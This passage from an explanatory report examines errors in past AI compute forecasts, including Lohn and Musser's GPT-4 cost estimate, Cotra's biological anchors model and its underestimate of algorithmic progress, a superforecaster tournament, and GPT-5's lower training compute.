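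Their estimate for GPT-4 used a faulty ratio of training tokens to parameters. Before OpenAI released the model, they defined GPT-4 as a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3. Using OpenAI's 2020 scaling equations, they calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. That is enough compute to train a model of that size on only about 370 billion tokens. Training it at the later Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would take about 950 times as much compute.

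The target was also poor, because parameter count does not measure capability. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of the size Lohn and Musser assumed for GPT-4. The errors in the target and the ratio partly cancelled, which made the $200 million figure look more reasonable than the method behind it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI. She based her estimates of the compute required on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs or all the computation animals' brains performed during evolution. She then projected how fast algorithmic progress would reduce the requirement and spending and cheaper chips would increase the supply. According to Hadshar, who compared the inputs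 with other forecasts, Cotra's model gave a probability of about 46 percent that the required compute would be affordable by 2050. Cotra's own median date was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* assesses Cotra's forecast using a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her growth rates with Epoch AI's later estimates. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. She expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, but the later estimate was threefold. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied.

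The next table shows how much each error matters if effective compute has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, which is roughly the growth required. It simplifies her model by holding every growth rate constant.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of Cotra's | 3.6× | 22 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch AI's rate for physical compute | 4.7× | 18 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch AI's rate for algorithmic progress | 8.3× | 13 |
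| All of Epoch AI's | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress removes most of the difference. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's measurement of image classifiers, which implied 1.7-fold progress a year. She then lowered the rate because she thought a transformative model would be harder to improve than a narrow one. Astral Codex Ten argues that this adjustment was in the wrong direction, because progress is faster on difficult tasks where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements. Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

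By contrast, her much-criticised choice of biological comparisons made little difference to the forecast. The high and low comparisons roughly cancelled out, and using only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

Crox's correction moves the date in a related model by Tom Davidson from 2043 to 2030, which shows that a mistake in one growth rate can move a forecast by about a decade. The new date agrees with many current expectations, but that does not prove the corrected model is right. Astral Codex Ten grades Cotra's date against what forecasters now believe, because nobody has yet observed the outcome. The estimate of the compute required could still be wrong, and the threefold rate for algorithms has a wide margin of error.

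A larger group of forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and 89 subject experts. Some of the questions matched Cotra's inputs. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in 2022, so training costs had passed the superforecasters' figure before the tournament's results came out. Hadshar finds it striking that their forecasts were already inaccurate, since they had more recent information than Cotra and were predicting a nearer date.

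### GPT-5 and the missing increase in training compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was more capable, although Epoch AI judges that it probably took less training compute. A forecaster who assumed a fixed ratio of capability to training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model.

Better post-training is a likely reason, as in the step from DeepSeek-V3 to R1. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a six-month-old model with about a third of its training compute. A somewhat smaller run could therefore still produce a better model, and the error was in the assumed ratio of compute to capability.

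OpenAI's total capacity still roughly tripled that year. Anyone who predicted its chip orders from the size of its latest training run would have expected them to fall.
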